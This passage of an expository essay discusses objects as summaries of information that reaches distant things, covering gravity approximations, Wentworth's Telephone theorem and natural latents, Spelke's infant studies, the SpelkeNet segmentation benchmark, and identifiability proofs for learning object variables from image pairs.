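Some facts about an object's inside do reach distant things through the constants. A lead weight hidden in a die shifts its centre of mass, and someone who watches enough rolls will notice. A raw egg has a shell but isn't rigid throughout. If someone stops a spinning raw egg for an instant and lets go, it starts turning again because the liquid inside never stopped. A summary of the raw egg has to include the liquid's motion, whereas a hard-boiled egg needs only the twelve numbers.

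### Two masses seen from far away

Gravity acts across empty space, so we can't appeal to a solid surface to explain why a distant object feels so little of the detail. Instead, distance blurs it. Put two masses of m/2 at a distance a on either side of a centre, and measure their pull at a point on the line through them, a distance r from the centre. The pull per unit of mass there is

(Gm/2) · [1/(r − a)² + 1/(r + a)²]

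where G is the gravitational constant. A single mass m at the centre would pull with Gm/r². Dividing the first by the second and writing x for a/r gives

(1 + x²)/(1 − x²)² = 1 + 3x² + 5x⁴ + …

so the error from treating the pair as one mass is about 3(a/r)². There is no term in a/r because the nearer mass pulls harder by about as much as the farther one pulls less. This works because we put the single mass at the centre of mass; anywhere else would leave an error that shrinks more slowly.

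| Distance from the centre | True pull compared with one central mass, along the line | The same, at right angles to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 122% stronger | 28% weaker |
| 10a | 3.05% stronger | 1.5% weaker |
| 100a | 0.03% stronger | 0.015% weaker |

At a distance of ten times a, an instrument accurate to 1% could still detect which way the pair was pointing. At a hundred times a, it could detect only the total mass and the position of the centre. The length of the summary therefore depends on how accurately the distant thing responds. Treating a Sun-sized star four light years away as a single point would introduce an error of about one part in 10¹⁵, even if all its mass sat at two opposite points on its surface.

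If a ball's material is arranged evenly around its centre, treating the ball as a point with the same mass gives exactly the right gravitational pull at any distance outside it. Nobody outside could therefore use gravity to tell a hollow ball of this kind from a solid one of the same mass.

The effects of fine, repeated detail fade fastest with distance. If a flat slab has ridges spaced a distance λ apart, the part of its gravity that varies from ridge to ridge shrinks with height z as e^(−2πz/λ), or by a factor of about 500 for every λ of height. One centimetre above ridges a millimetre apart, this variation is weaker by a factor of more than 10²⁷. The same formula applies to steady electric and magnetic fields, so even when two magnets attract each other strongly across a gap, the force depends little on their fine structure.

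### The Telephone theorem

Most influences reach distant things through many steps. *The Telephone Theorem*, also by Wentworth, compares this to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. One of his examples is measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Each layer of air passes on what it received from the layer before, with some noise.

The theorem applies to a sequence of variables M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the example, M₀ is the toaster's state and the others are successive layers of air. Wentworth obtains such sequences by drawing nested boundaries around part of a causal graph, so that any influence from the inside must cross every boundary to get out. The layers can also be snapshots of the same system at successive times.

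Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review and critique of Wentworth's programme, give a formal statement. The variables can be discrete or have smooth probability densities. There is then a summary fₙ(Mₙ) of each layer such that

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ))

and the summaries settle down to a limit as n grows. The proof is short. Information about M₀ can only fall from one layer to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must approach some limit. Once it is close to the limit, each further step loses almost nothing.

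*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves a companion result about layers between which no information about M₀ is lost. For variables with finitely many values, layers n and n + 1 hold equal information about M₀ exactly when fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, where fₙ and fₙ₊₁ give summaries that hold everything the two layers reveal about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. For example, the total energy and the number of molecules in a sealed, insulated box of gas satisfy such constraints because they stay the same from one moment to the next, while collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules.

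A simple case of the theorem shows how much information imperfect copying loses. If a yes-or-no message has a 1% chance of being reversed at each step, the first listener receives 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth receives 0.56 and the hundredth only 0.013. With perfect copying, every listener would receive the full bit.

But information can also survive noisy copying if there are enough copies. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. After many rounds, no single string is a reliable record of the original length, but the average length in each round stays close to the average in the round before, and gets closer as the strings multiply. If the error in each cut has standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the average's total error approaches σ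 over many rounds but never exceeds it, so the average is always at least as accurate as one direct copy.

The theorem establishes less about objects than its name suggests. Lang and colleagues stress that the shortness of the surviving summary is a fact about our universe and doesn't follow from the mathematics. A reader commenting on Wentworth's essay calls the mathematics close to tautological. In the proof, fₙ is what someone who observed layer n would believe about M₀, so the theorem amounts to the fact that these beliefs eventually stop changing. The same reader points out that M₀ stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that one summary can be used to predict many different distant things.

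Lang and colleagues also object that the theorem is about an endless series of layers, while useful summaries apply at ordinary distances. How fast a gear is turning matters to someone standing a few feet away, but that information, like the gear's atomic vibrations, is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. The theorem doesn't explain why information would be lost in distinct stages, with the vibrations fading within a millimetre and the rotation still detectable across the workshop. The calculations for solids and gravity do explain this, because they depend on how stiff a body is and how far away the observer stands.

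### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the endless chain with a condition on two or more observed parts of a system, X₁ to Xₙ. A latent variable Λ is an unobserved quantity that someone uses to explain what they observe, and it is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are statistically independent of each other.
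- Redundancy: each part, taken alone, is enough to work out Λ.

Mediation means that Λ contains all the information the parts share, and redundancy means that it contains only that information. Their standard example is a gas at a steady temperature. We can estimate the temperature well from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent of the gas.

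Two parts X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and the parts are independent given this shared value. Many systems don't have even an approximate natural latent. For approximate latents, Wentworth and Lorell measure failures of redundancy by entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about the latent Λ after seeing one part.

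Their first theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. If X₁ and X₂ are connected only through Λ, and each alone reveals some fact, then Λ must determine that fact. They illustrate the approximate version with a coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

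Their second theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Both variables satisfy mediation. Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. Hers has to be redundant because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂.

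If the position of a cup is a natural latent of its parts, two observers who agree about how those parts are related must both have the cup's position in their models. They may represent it differently, and Wentworth and Lorell guarantee only that each could translate the other's version. Lang and colleagues had earlier raised a related problem for Wentworth's programme. A gear's temperature and speed can both be read from many places, but so can any mixture of the two, such as twice the temperature plus three times the speed. None of the results they reviewed explains why people track temperature and speed separately rather than tracking such mixtures.

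### Is a solid block a natural latent of its chips?

We can mentally divide a steel block into chips one millimetre across and let each Xᵢ be the positions and velocities of the atoms in one chip. The candidate for Λ is then the twelve numbers that describe the block's position, orientation and motion.

If we know the block's shape and where each chip sits in it, the information from different chips is largely redundant, because we can work out the block's position, orientation and motion from any one of them. Random vibration of the atoms makes the result slightly less precise. At room temperature, one chip's motion gives the velocity of a point ten centimetres away to within a few thousandths of a millimetre per second.

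The chips have to be big enough. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* suggests that a patch of a hundred or so atoms would give a reasonably precise estimate of a spinning gear's speed. But in steel at room temperature, the average velocity of a hundred atoms fluctuates by about 20 metres per second, while the rim of a ten-centimetre gear turning a thousand times a minute moves at only five metres per second.

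Mediation also holds approximately for chips that are far apart. In classical physics, the random thermal velocities of different atoms are independent, so once we know how the block as a whole is moving, measuring one chip's atoms gives us no further information about the velocities in another. The atoms' positions are less independent, since squeezing one chip squeezes its neighbours. If someone strikes the block so that it rings, every chip takes part in the same vibration, so Λ has to include its strength and phase. Λ also has to include the block's temperature if we don't know it, since we can measure it from any chip.

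Mass and shape fail the redundancy condition if we don't know them in advance. For example, we can't tell how long a block is from a chip off one end. But they pass easily if we take the parts to be the whole block at two different times, because each snapshot shows both properties. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell say that when some of a system's properties persist while the others become thoroughly mixed, the persistent ones are approximately a natural latent between an early state and a late one.

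### The choice of variables

Everything so far depends on how we divide the world into variables. Lang and colleagues give the example of two particles known to be either both to the left of some point or both to the right. We can learn which side they are on from either particle, so the pair contains redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In those terms, we can learn the side only from the centre of mass, so there may be no redundant information.

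This is the same problem as with the two blocks and their sum and difference. One reply is that physical influences travel from place to place, so variables that each describe one small region are better candidates for describing objects than variables that combine distant regions. This fits how eyes and hands work, since each gathers information or acts in one place at a time. We can still describe each region however we like, because relabelling the contents of a single region doesn't change the information it shares with others.

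The reply is incomplete. Physicists commonly describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Even if we allow only changes that mix neighbouring regions, a series of them can mix regions that are far apart. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that the two observers agree on a way to divide what they observe into parts. For blocks on a table, the reason to prefer the usual division is independent manipulability, not the theorems.

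### Information that no single part holds

Redundancy is too strict a requirement for many familiar things, such as dogs. We can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, because nearly all the same kinds of atom occur in each. The information that something is a dog is spread over many atoms, and we can see it only by looking at them together. The same could be true of a tiny machine built atom by atom, if we couldn't tell from any one component what the whole machine was doing.

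Using larger parts sometimes solves the problem. A sample of cells contains the dog's DNA, and two photographs of the dog, taken at different times, each show its shape. We could also weaken redundancy so that Λ only has to be recoverable when any one part is missing. Information about the dog passes that test easily, but so does far too much other information, because removing one atom hardly changes anything.

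A condition between these extremes would require a random sample of, say, 2% of the atoms to be enough. A ten-kilogram dog has about 10²⁷ atoms, so 2% of them would still trace its outline in great detail. But mediation fails, because the sample mixes atoms from all over the body. If one atom is in the sample and its neighbour isn't, the first one's position helps to locate the second, even when we already know the dog's shape. Parts that are far apart do satisfy mediation, but they may not show the whole dog.

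A random 2% may also be enough because the information exists only in combination, as with the two coins and the note of whether they match. Nobody has yet stated a condition that covers dogs and excludes such cases. One suggestion is to look for shared information at each level in turn, from atoms to molecules to cells to organs. For a rigid block, the difficulty affects only shape and mass, since any chip is enough to determine the block's position and motion.

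### Small details that travel far

The ink in one printed letter weighs perhaps a hundred-thousandth of a gram, yet changing that letter in a will can change who inherits a house. Light carries such detail across a room far better than gravity does, because it can travel a long way without blurring patterns coarser than its wavelength. Finer patterns fade rapidly with distance, much like the ridged slab's gravity.

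Light could in principle reveal about 40 billion spots, each half a thousandth of a millimetre across, on one face of a ten-centimetre block. An eye one metre away can distinguish about a hundred thousand. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of atoms in the block, but far larger than twelve.

The proposal can accommodate print, because the text on a page counts as information relevant far away and so belongs in the summary. But the summary will then not always be short. How much it must include depends on which distant things we want to predict. A ball rolling past the page follows the same path whatever the print says, while a reader may respond very differently. A summary for predicting the motion of lifeless things is therefore much shorter than one for scenes with people or cameras.

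*Pointing to a Flower* considers a related objection. A physicist several metres away might map the inside of a flower using microwaves, so detail about its cells seems to escape all the time. Wentworth replies that we can count the microwaves as nearby, and that their information is usually lost when they hit other matter. The information matters only if it reaches another object intact, which takes an instrument made to detect it. This reply works for microwaves but less well for visible light, because eyes are made to detect it and are common.

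Lang and colleagues add that information can arrive in a form nobody can use. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function may contain all the information in the input, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, even though nobody could recover the input. A summary based on information alone will therefore include some facts that no real observer can use.

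Computer memory is a harder case. Each cell stores a bit as an electric charge, and programmers normally ignore everything about the charge except the bit. But reading one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. A comment on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raises this effect, known as row hammer, as a puzzle for the theory. The predictive version mostly holds, because ordinary programs rarely read memory in that pattern, so the exact charges rarely help to predict anything else. The interventional version fails, because an attacker can choose the pattern on purpose and produce effects that the bits alone don't explain. Similarly, a summary of a cup that predicts well while people handle it gently may be useless if someone looks for the one tap that cracks the glaze.

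### Does distant information pick out objects?

Someone must draw the boundaries before applying the Telephone theorem and choose the parts before looking for a natural latent, so neither result can find objects on its own. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth tries to compute the boundary instead. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a garden. A user draws a line around one flower at the start, and a program must then track that flower as it grows, moves and replaces most of its molecules.

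Wentworth proposes following the flower over time by finding the boundary that keeps the summary f(X) as short as possible, compared with slightly different boundaries. Tracking its original molecules fails because they leave, tracking its original region fails if it moves, and tracking its appearance fails if it wilts or another flower looks the same. Suppose the flower drifts to the right, out of a boundary that stays where it was. Its cells keep much the same arrangement, so the cells inside the boundary at the start reveal a great deal about things outside it later, and the summary has to include all of that. If the boundary moves with the flower, that arrangement stays inside and the summary can leave it out.

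A boundary could meet the criterion trivially by weaving around every particle that interacts with the flower, so Wentworth adds a penalty for complicated boundaries. He also argues that a petal would itself qualify as an object, but the north half of a flower or a particular cubic metre of air would not.

We can see why from a uniform block. If we draw a boundary around its left part, the boundary makes a flat cut through the block, and the atoms just on one side of the cut carry a lot of information about those just on the other. Moving the cut along the block changes which atoms these are but not how many, so the summary stays about the same length until the cut reaches the end of the block, where the summary suddenly shortens. The half-way cut is no better than the cuts near it. A petal joined to the flower by a narrow base is different, because moving the cut away from the base in either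 direction makes the cut wider.

The rule still allows objects that are too large. A boundary around both the red block and the blue block is also better than slightly different ones, since moving any part of that boundary into either block would lengthen the summary. In the flower example, the user's first drawing indicates which boundary to use, but a program looking at an unfamiliar table has no such drawing.

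One possible remedy is to divide a scene into as many objects as we can without increasing the total count of numbers needed to describe their positions and motions. A rigid block needs twelve numbers. Treating its halves as two objects would take twenty-four, twelve of them redundant, so the block stays whole. Two separate blocks need twenty-four numbers whether we treat them as one object or two, so they stay separate. A door stays part of its car because it adds only an angle and a speed to the car's twelve numbers, whereas a separate object would need twelve of its own.

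The count works because it uses position and motion. Other shared information would group things differently: all the chips in a room may have the same temperature, and blocks sawn from one plank share their grain and density, but neither fact makes them one object. We therefore have to choose which information to count, and a description by position already contains much of the structure we hoped to find. Given that description, the information that reaches distant things can help to pick out objects as well as summarise them.

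A commenter on *Pointing to a Flower* argues that human purposes and language also affect how we divide up the world. Wentworth replies, much as Greff and colleagues do, that the task only selects among the few divisions that the structure of the world allows. He adds that a culture might have a word for the north half of a flower if that half got more sun, since it would then carry information about its surroundings. In slides, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that we can choose chunks of the world that have short summaries.

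The flower simulation would take too much computing power to run, so Wentworth suggests testing the method on a water wave. A wave moves and changes shape while the water in it is constantly replaced. If the method tracked the wave successfully, it would treat the wave as an object, even though nobody can pick up a wave and move it elsewhere.

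## Do people pick out objects by how they move and push one another?

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, reviewed experiments on infants a few months old and concluded that they divide a scene into bodies that move as connected wholes, move separately from one another, and tend to affect each other only by touching. Young infants don't yet know what most kinds of thing look like, so studying them is a way to check whether people instead find objects by colour, outline and familiarity, and learn only later that those objects move separately.

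### Spelke's principles

The 1990 article explains these results with four principles. Cohesion means that two points on visible surfaces belong to the same object only if an unbroken path of surface joins them. Boundedness means that they belong to different objects only if no such path exists. Neighbouring points count as joined if they are next to each other in depth and stay next to each other as they move, so two touching blocks that slide past each other are not joined. Rigidity means that viewers see surfaces as moving rigidly whenever the scene allows it. No action at a distance means that viewers see separated objects as moving independently whenever the scene allows it.

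Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, gives a shorter list, which also covers how infants reason about objects they can't see.

| Principle | What infants expect | Closest causal idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries. | Joint motion, which is what a push on one object produces |
| Continuity | An object follows one connected path and does not pass through obstacles. | Neither test, though both need a way to tell that an object seen now is the one seen earlier |
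| Contact | Objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch. | Sparse local interaction |

The contact principle is stricter than sparse local interaction, which allows two magnets to affect each other without touching. The principle also applies only to inanimate objects. Spelke cites evidence that infants accept one person affecting another from a distance.

None of the listed principles covers independent manipulability, since they describe how things move, not who moved them. But when a hand lifts a cup, all the parts of the cup move together while the table stays still, so a viewer who relies on cohesion will separate the two correctly. Shadows break these principles because, as Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out, they merge when they meet and move along with a lamp they never touch.

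### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested 32 infants with an average age of just under four months. Half of them watched a tilted rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that hid its middle. This was repeated until they looked for only half as long as at first. They then saw two moving displays in turn without the block, one of a complete rod and one of two short rods with a gap between them. Infants usually look longer at what seems newer, so if they had taken the original display for two short rods, they should have looked longer at the complete one.

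The infants instead looked much longer at the broken rod, and their interest in the complete one did not recover. Infants in a comparison group, who had seen only the top of the rod move, looked equally at both displays.

Kellman and Spelke suggest how the principle of no action at a distance could lead to this result. If separate things don't act on each other across a gap, two ends that move together are probably connected. This inference can be wrong, and it often was in this experiment, because for half of the infants the "rod" behind the block was really two pieces with a hidden gap between them.

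When the rod stood still, infants looked equally at the complete and broken versions, even if its colour was uniform and its edges lined up. When it moved, they saw it as one object just as readily if its visible parts differed in colour and texture. Adults shown the same displays used both motion and appearance.

Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) then tested whether the cue was the rod's own motion or the motion of its image in the eye. They put four-month-olds in a chair that swung back and forth. In one condition, the rod was still, so its image shifted as the baby moved. In the other, the rod moved with the baby, which cancelled the shift. Only the infants in the second condition treated the rod as connected. The cue is therefore the movement of a body through space, which is also the subject of the causal tests.

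In 1996, however, Slater, Johnson and colleagues found that newborns respond to the moving rod as if it were unconnected pieces. Either the ability to use the motion develops during the first months, or newborns can't yet see the motion well enough. By seven months, infants also see a stationary figure as connected if its colour is uniform and its edges line up. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) note evidence that infants at three to four months are also sensitive to how close together things are and whether they share an enclosed region. It is therefore safer to say that infants at that age rely mostly on motion than that they rely only on motion.

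### Touching, separating and launching

A second group of experiments tested where infants see one object end and the next begin. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) studied how infants reached for two objects, since a baby who sees two things as one tends to reach for them as a whole. Summarising this and related work with three- to five-month-olds, Spelke reports that infants treated two objects as separate if one moved relative to the other, even when they touched the whole time. Infants also treated stationary objects as separate if there was a visible gap between them, including a gap in depth. But they treated two stationary objects that touched as a single unit, and three-month-olds did so even when the two differed in colour, texture and shape.

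The pairwise version of sparse interaction is wrong in the same way about a cup on a table. Relative motion corrects the error in both cases. Spelke accepts that her principles also can't find the boundary between a horse and its rider, who touch and move together, and that people must need some knowledge of horses and riders to find it. The principles still narrow the possibilities, because they rule out an object made of the rider's head and a tree behind it.

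In most of these studies the infants only watched. Streri and Spelke (1988) let four-month-olds make the changes themselves. The infants held a ring in each hand, hidden under a cloth. A rigid link joined the rings for some infants, while for others the rings moved freely. The infants could feel this difference but never touched the space between the rings. Those with freely moving rings later looked longer at a picture of joined rings, and those with linked rings looked longer at separate ones. Of the infant experiments, this one comes closest to testing independent manipulability, because the babies moved one ring, felt whether the other followed, and came to expect either one object or two.

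The earliest evidence for the contact principle comes from Ball (1973). Infants saw one object disappear behind a screen, and then a second object, half-hidden on the far side, began to move in the same direction. Once they had lost interest, they saw the whole event without the screen. If the first object stopped short of the second, they looked longer than infants who hadn't seen the hidden version, apparently because they had assumed a collision. Spelke reports a successful replication in 1993 and similar findings with other methods in infants as young as three months.

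Leslie and Keeble (1987) studied collisions in full view. They showed six-month-olds a film in which one block ran into another and launched it, or a film in which the second block moved only after a pause, and then played the same film backwards. Reversal changes the direction and order of the movements equally in both films, but it swaps the pushing block with the pushed block only in the launch. Infants who had watched the launch regained more interest at the reversal than those who had watched the delayed version. Van de Walle and colleagues cite this study and Ball's as evidence that infants expect objects to influence each other when, and only when, they touch. Leslie and Keeble varied the delay and not the distance, so their comparison on its own shows that infants notice which block launched the other. Ball's study bears more directly on whether infants expect contact.

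### Coarse bodies and detailed shapes

Predicting a collision requires some idea of where an object's surface is, but perhaps only a rough one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning*, propose that adults keep two descriptions of an object, a coarse "body" for tracking it and predicting what it will hit, and a detailed "shape" for recognising it. Video games similarly draw a detailed figure on the screen but calculate collisions using a simpler one, such as a box or a cylinder.

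The researchers tested this with irregular flat shapes with a hollow on one side and a bulge on the other. If people use a coarse body that partly fills in hollows, they should act as if another object reaches the surface of a hollow sooner than it does.

In the first task, 147 participants watched one shape move towards another and stop, and the second then moved off. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the first had caused the second to move. Ratings fell as the gap between the shapes grew, but more slowly when the first approached a hollow than when it approached a bulge. The fitted curves give about 6.9 for both with no gap, and 4.7 for the hollow and 3.8 for the bulge with a gap of 20 pixels.

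In the second task, the target faded from view and 178 participants pressed a key when they thought the moving shape had reached it. After a correction for each person's usual timing error, they pressed an average of 34 milliseconds late for bulges and 2 milliseconds late for hollows. The difference grew with longer waits, perhaps because their memory of the body became coarser.

The third task tested whether people notice when a shape passes behind a screen and comes out with a small piece added. The 56 participants noticed a piece that filled the innermost part of a hollow 19 percentage points less often than a piece of the same size on a bulge, and 22 points less often than a piece placed elsewhere within a larger hollow. If people represented each object by the outline of a rubber band stretched around it, the two additions inside hollows should have been equally hard to spot. The shape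 people use to represent an object seems to lie between that outline and the true one.

These results fit the idea that a short summary of an object is enough to predict most of its effects, and people seem to shorten it further by simplifying the shape. The evidence for two separate descriptions is weaker. Li and colleagues expected changes inside the coarse body to become easier to notice in still pictures, but people had the same relative difficulty with hollows. People were nearly perfect only when they could compare two shapes side by side for as long as they liked. This shows that they can use fine detail, but the task was also much easier and didn't require recognising a familiar object.

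### Segments defined by pokes

Spelke's experiments test what infants treat as one thing, while the work on Spelke segments tests whether a computer can find what would move together in a photograph. Venkatesh and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, SpelkeBench, contains 500 images with outlines of such segments. Most of the outlines came from an existing collection of labelled photographs, after the researchers removed those of sky and ground, then those of fixtures such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They outlined movable objects by hand in pictures from robot recordings. The correct answers are people's judgements about what would move, since nobody physically tested the objects in the photographs. Because it leaves out fixtures such as sinks, the benchmark covers what someone could ordinarily move, not everything that is movable in principle.

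Their model, SpelkeNet, learned from about 7,000 hours of video to predict how each part of a picture will move. To find a segment, the researchers specify a small movement at one spot, which they call a virtual poke, and the model fills in the movement of the rest. They tell it that the camera is still, so that it doesn't explain the poke as a shift of the whole view. They repeat this with eight pokes in different directions and three predictions for each, because the same poke can have several outcomes. When someone's hand moves, for instance, the person may be waving or walking away. Each pixel u then gets the score

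s(u) = (1/R) Σ fᵣ · mᵣ(u)

where R is the number of pokes, fᵣ is the direction and size of poke r, and mᵣ(u) is the average movement the model predicts at that pixel. The product is positive when the pixel moves the same way as the poke and negative when it moves the opposite way. A pixel on the poked object follows every poke and gets a high score. If the model expects a passing car to drive left whatever the poke, the car's products largely cancel. The segment consists of the pixels that score above a cut-off.

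Average recall is the share of labelled segments that a method finds, averaged over stricter and looser standards for a match. Mean overlap is the area shared by the predicted and labelled segments, divided by the total area they cover together. Each method received a point on the object to be outlined and scored as follows.

| Method | Average recall | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.54 | 0.68 |
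| SAM2, the second Segment Anything Model, trained on human-drawn outlines | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual World Models, an earlier poking method | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| DINOv1, based on learned visual features | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Poking in several directions improves recall. In the 2026 follow-up, Venkatesh and colleagues raised it from 0.38 to 0.53 by using eight pokes instead of one.

SpelkeNet loses part of its advantage over SAM2 when the methods have to find all the objects without a starting point. SAM2 then has better recall (0.62 against 0.46) and better overlap (0.68 against 0.57), because it proposes many segments. Only 11% of them match a labelled object, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that SpelkeNet sometimes pokes in unhelpful places or groups the results badly. SpelkeNet's segments were more useful for editing photographs. In tests with the researchers'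 own editing program, moved objects overlapped their correct new positions by 0.78 with SpelkeNet's segments and by 0.63 with those from the Segment Anything Model.

A virtual poke only approximates independent manipulability. When the researchers poke the bottom item in a stack, the segment includes everything resting on it, though the poke acts directly on only one object. The 2026 paper measures this dependence by having the model estimate, for each pair of objects, the probability that the second moves if the first does. The program then takes a stack apart by repeatedly removing the object whose movement would disturb the others least, much as a person would start from the top.

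Shadows are a further difficulty for SpelkeNet, because it learned from recordings which movements go together. When one spot is poked, it predicts what else is probably moving, given that the spot is. Since a shadow usually moves because its block does, a perfect predictor of ordinary video should respond to a poke on the shadow by moving the block. But a person can't move a block by pushing on its shadow. The method therefore measures which things move together. This usually identifies the same objects as testing what can be moved separately, because things that people move separately also move separately on film.

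### Do the cues work because of how the world is built?

These experiments are all evidence about perception, and people can use a cue that misleads them. The infants who watched two concealed pieces of rod saw one object, and two puppets moved on one stick could fool them just as easily. Joint motion is a good guide to objects only if things that move together are usually joined. The evidence that they usually are is the strength of the bonds inside solids and the weakness of the bonds between them, not the behaviour of infants.

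Young infants expect objects to follow continuous paths, but they don't seem to expect unsupported things to fall or moving things to keep going smoothly. This is surprising if they learn by watching, since they see things fall every day, and objects vanish from view and return whenever they move their eyes. Spelke observes that continuity has no exceptions among objects large enough to see, whereas a balloon doesn't fall and a rolling ball may swerve for no visible reason. She infers that infants begin with the most reliable rules rather than the most obvious ones, possibly because natural selection favoured them. If so, the fact that infants use a rule is some evidence that it holds. The argument works better for continuity than for contact, because magnets visibly move things without touching them.

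Spelke, crediting the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, also cautions that if people use a principle to pick out objects, they won't count anything that breaks it as an object, and so will never encounter a counterexample. Simon had a similar worry about nearly decomposable systems.

SpelkeNet avoids part of this problem because it was trained without object labels. It could learn which pixels move together only if they did so regularly in the videos. But people chose what to film and drew the outlines that counted as correct. Its scores therefore show that, in the kinds of scenes people record, what moves together agrees fairly well with what people judge to be movable objects.

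## Can objects be recovered from images by seeing which things change separately?

SpelkeNet finds movable objects in photographs fairly well, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right ones, even with unlimited video. Researchers have proved such guarantees for simpler settings. They prove identifiability, which means that any model that fits the data under stated assumptions must recover the true latent variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units. Here the latent variables are the quantities behind a picture, such as each block's position. Several of the proofs use pairs of pictures taken before and after a change to only a few latent variables, so the training data includes examples of independent manipulation.

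### Why single images are not enough

Suppose a red block and a blue block sit on a track at positions p₁ and p₂, and a function called the renderer draws an image from these two numbers. A learner is given only the images and has to find an encoder, a function that turns each image back into two numbers. The sum and difference of the positions fit the images just as well as the positions do, because another renderer could compute the positions from them and draw the same image. The true renderer therefore can't be identified from the images alone, however many there are.

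Requiring the latent variables to be statistically independent doesn't rule out variables that mix the two blocks. The sum and difference are independent too if the positions follow bell curves of equal width, and a similar construction works for other distributions. If each block is equally likely to be anywhere on the track, we can convert its position into a value on a bell curve by matching percentiles, take the sum and difference of the two values, and convert those back. The resulting variables are evenly spread and independent, like the original positions, but each depends on both blocks.

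Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, cite an earlier proof that, in general, a learner given only single images, drawn independently of one another, isn't guaranteed to recover the latent variables without further assumptions. They propose using pairs of images instead.

### What a pair of images adds

Someone photographs the track, moves one block by 5 centimetres, and photographs it again. The learner is given the information that exactly one latent variable changed, but not which block moved. It can therefore reject any encoder whose two outputs both change between the photographs.

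| Encoder's two outputs | Change when block 1 moves | Change when block 2 moves | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ and p₂ | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| 3p₂ + 1 and −2p₁ | 0 and −10 | 15 and 0 | Yes |
| p₁ and p₁ + p₂ | 5 and 5 | 0 and 5 | No |
| p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂ | 5 and 5 | 5 and −5 | No |

The encoder that lists the blocks in the opposite order and uses other units is harmless, since each output still describes one block. The pairs have to be varied because the encoder with outputs p₁ and p₁ + p₂ would pass if only block 2 ever moved.

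Locatello and colleagues prove a general version, in which the learner knows how many latent variables change in each pair but not which ones. The renderer must be smooth and reversible, and each variable must have some chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. With two blocks, this happens whenever the same block is unchanged in both pairs. As stated, the condition excludes a scene with four latent variables of which one changes at a time, because any two pairs then have at least two unchanged variables in common. Comparing three pairs would presumably solve this, since three different changes leave only one variable unchanged.

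In practice, a learner may not know how many variables changed either. The researchers' program finds the smallest and largest shifts in its estimates of the variables between the two images. It treats a variable as unchanged if its shift is below the midpoint of those two, and then gives it the same value in both images. The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five datasets, including photographs of a robot arm, and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. The models trained on pairs separated the latent variables more reliably, and did so best when few variables changed at once.

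The proof also requires the latent variables to be statistically independent. This is a serious restriction for objects, which can be statistically dependent, as forks and knives on dinner tables are.

### Pushes on correlated objects

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, removed the requirement of statistical independence. Write z for the list of true latent variables and δ for a change to it, such as the effect of a push. The learner sees an image x of the scene in state z and an image x̃ of it in state z + δ. It isn't told δ, so it makes a guess δ′ and adjusts the guess and its encoder f together to make the average of

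‖f(x̃) − f(x) − δ′‖²

as small as possible. An encoder that gives zero for every image, combined with guesses of zero, would score perfectly, so the guesses must between them cover every direction in the space of latent variables.

If the average reaches zero, a given push changes the encoder's output by the same amount wherever the blocks were beforehand. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, if the pushes are varied enough and the functions smooth enough, the output must then have the form

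f(x) = Az + c

where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant. Subtracting the outputs for the two images leaves Aδ = δ′. Now suppose that each push changes only one latent variable and that the learner makes only guesses of that kind. Each column of A can then have only one nonzero entry, so the encoder's outputs are the true variables, reordered and rescaled, with a constant added to each. The sum and difference fail because their matrix has two nonzero entries in every column.

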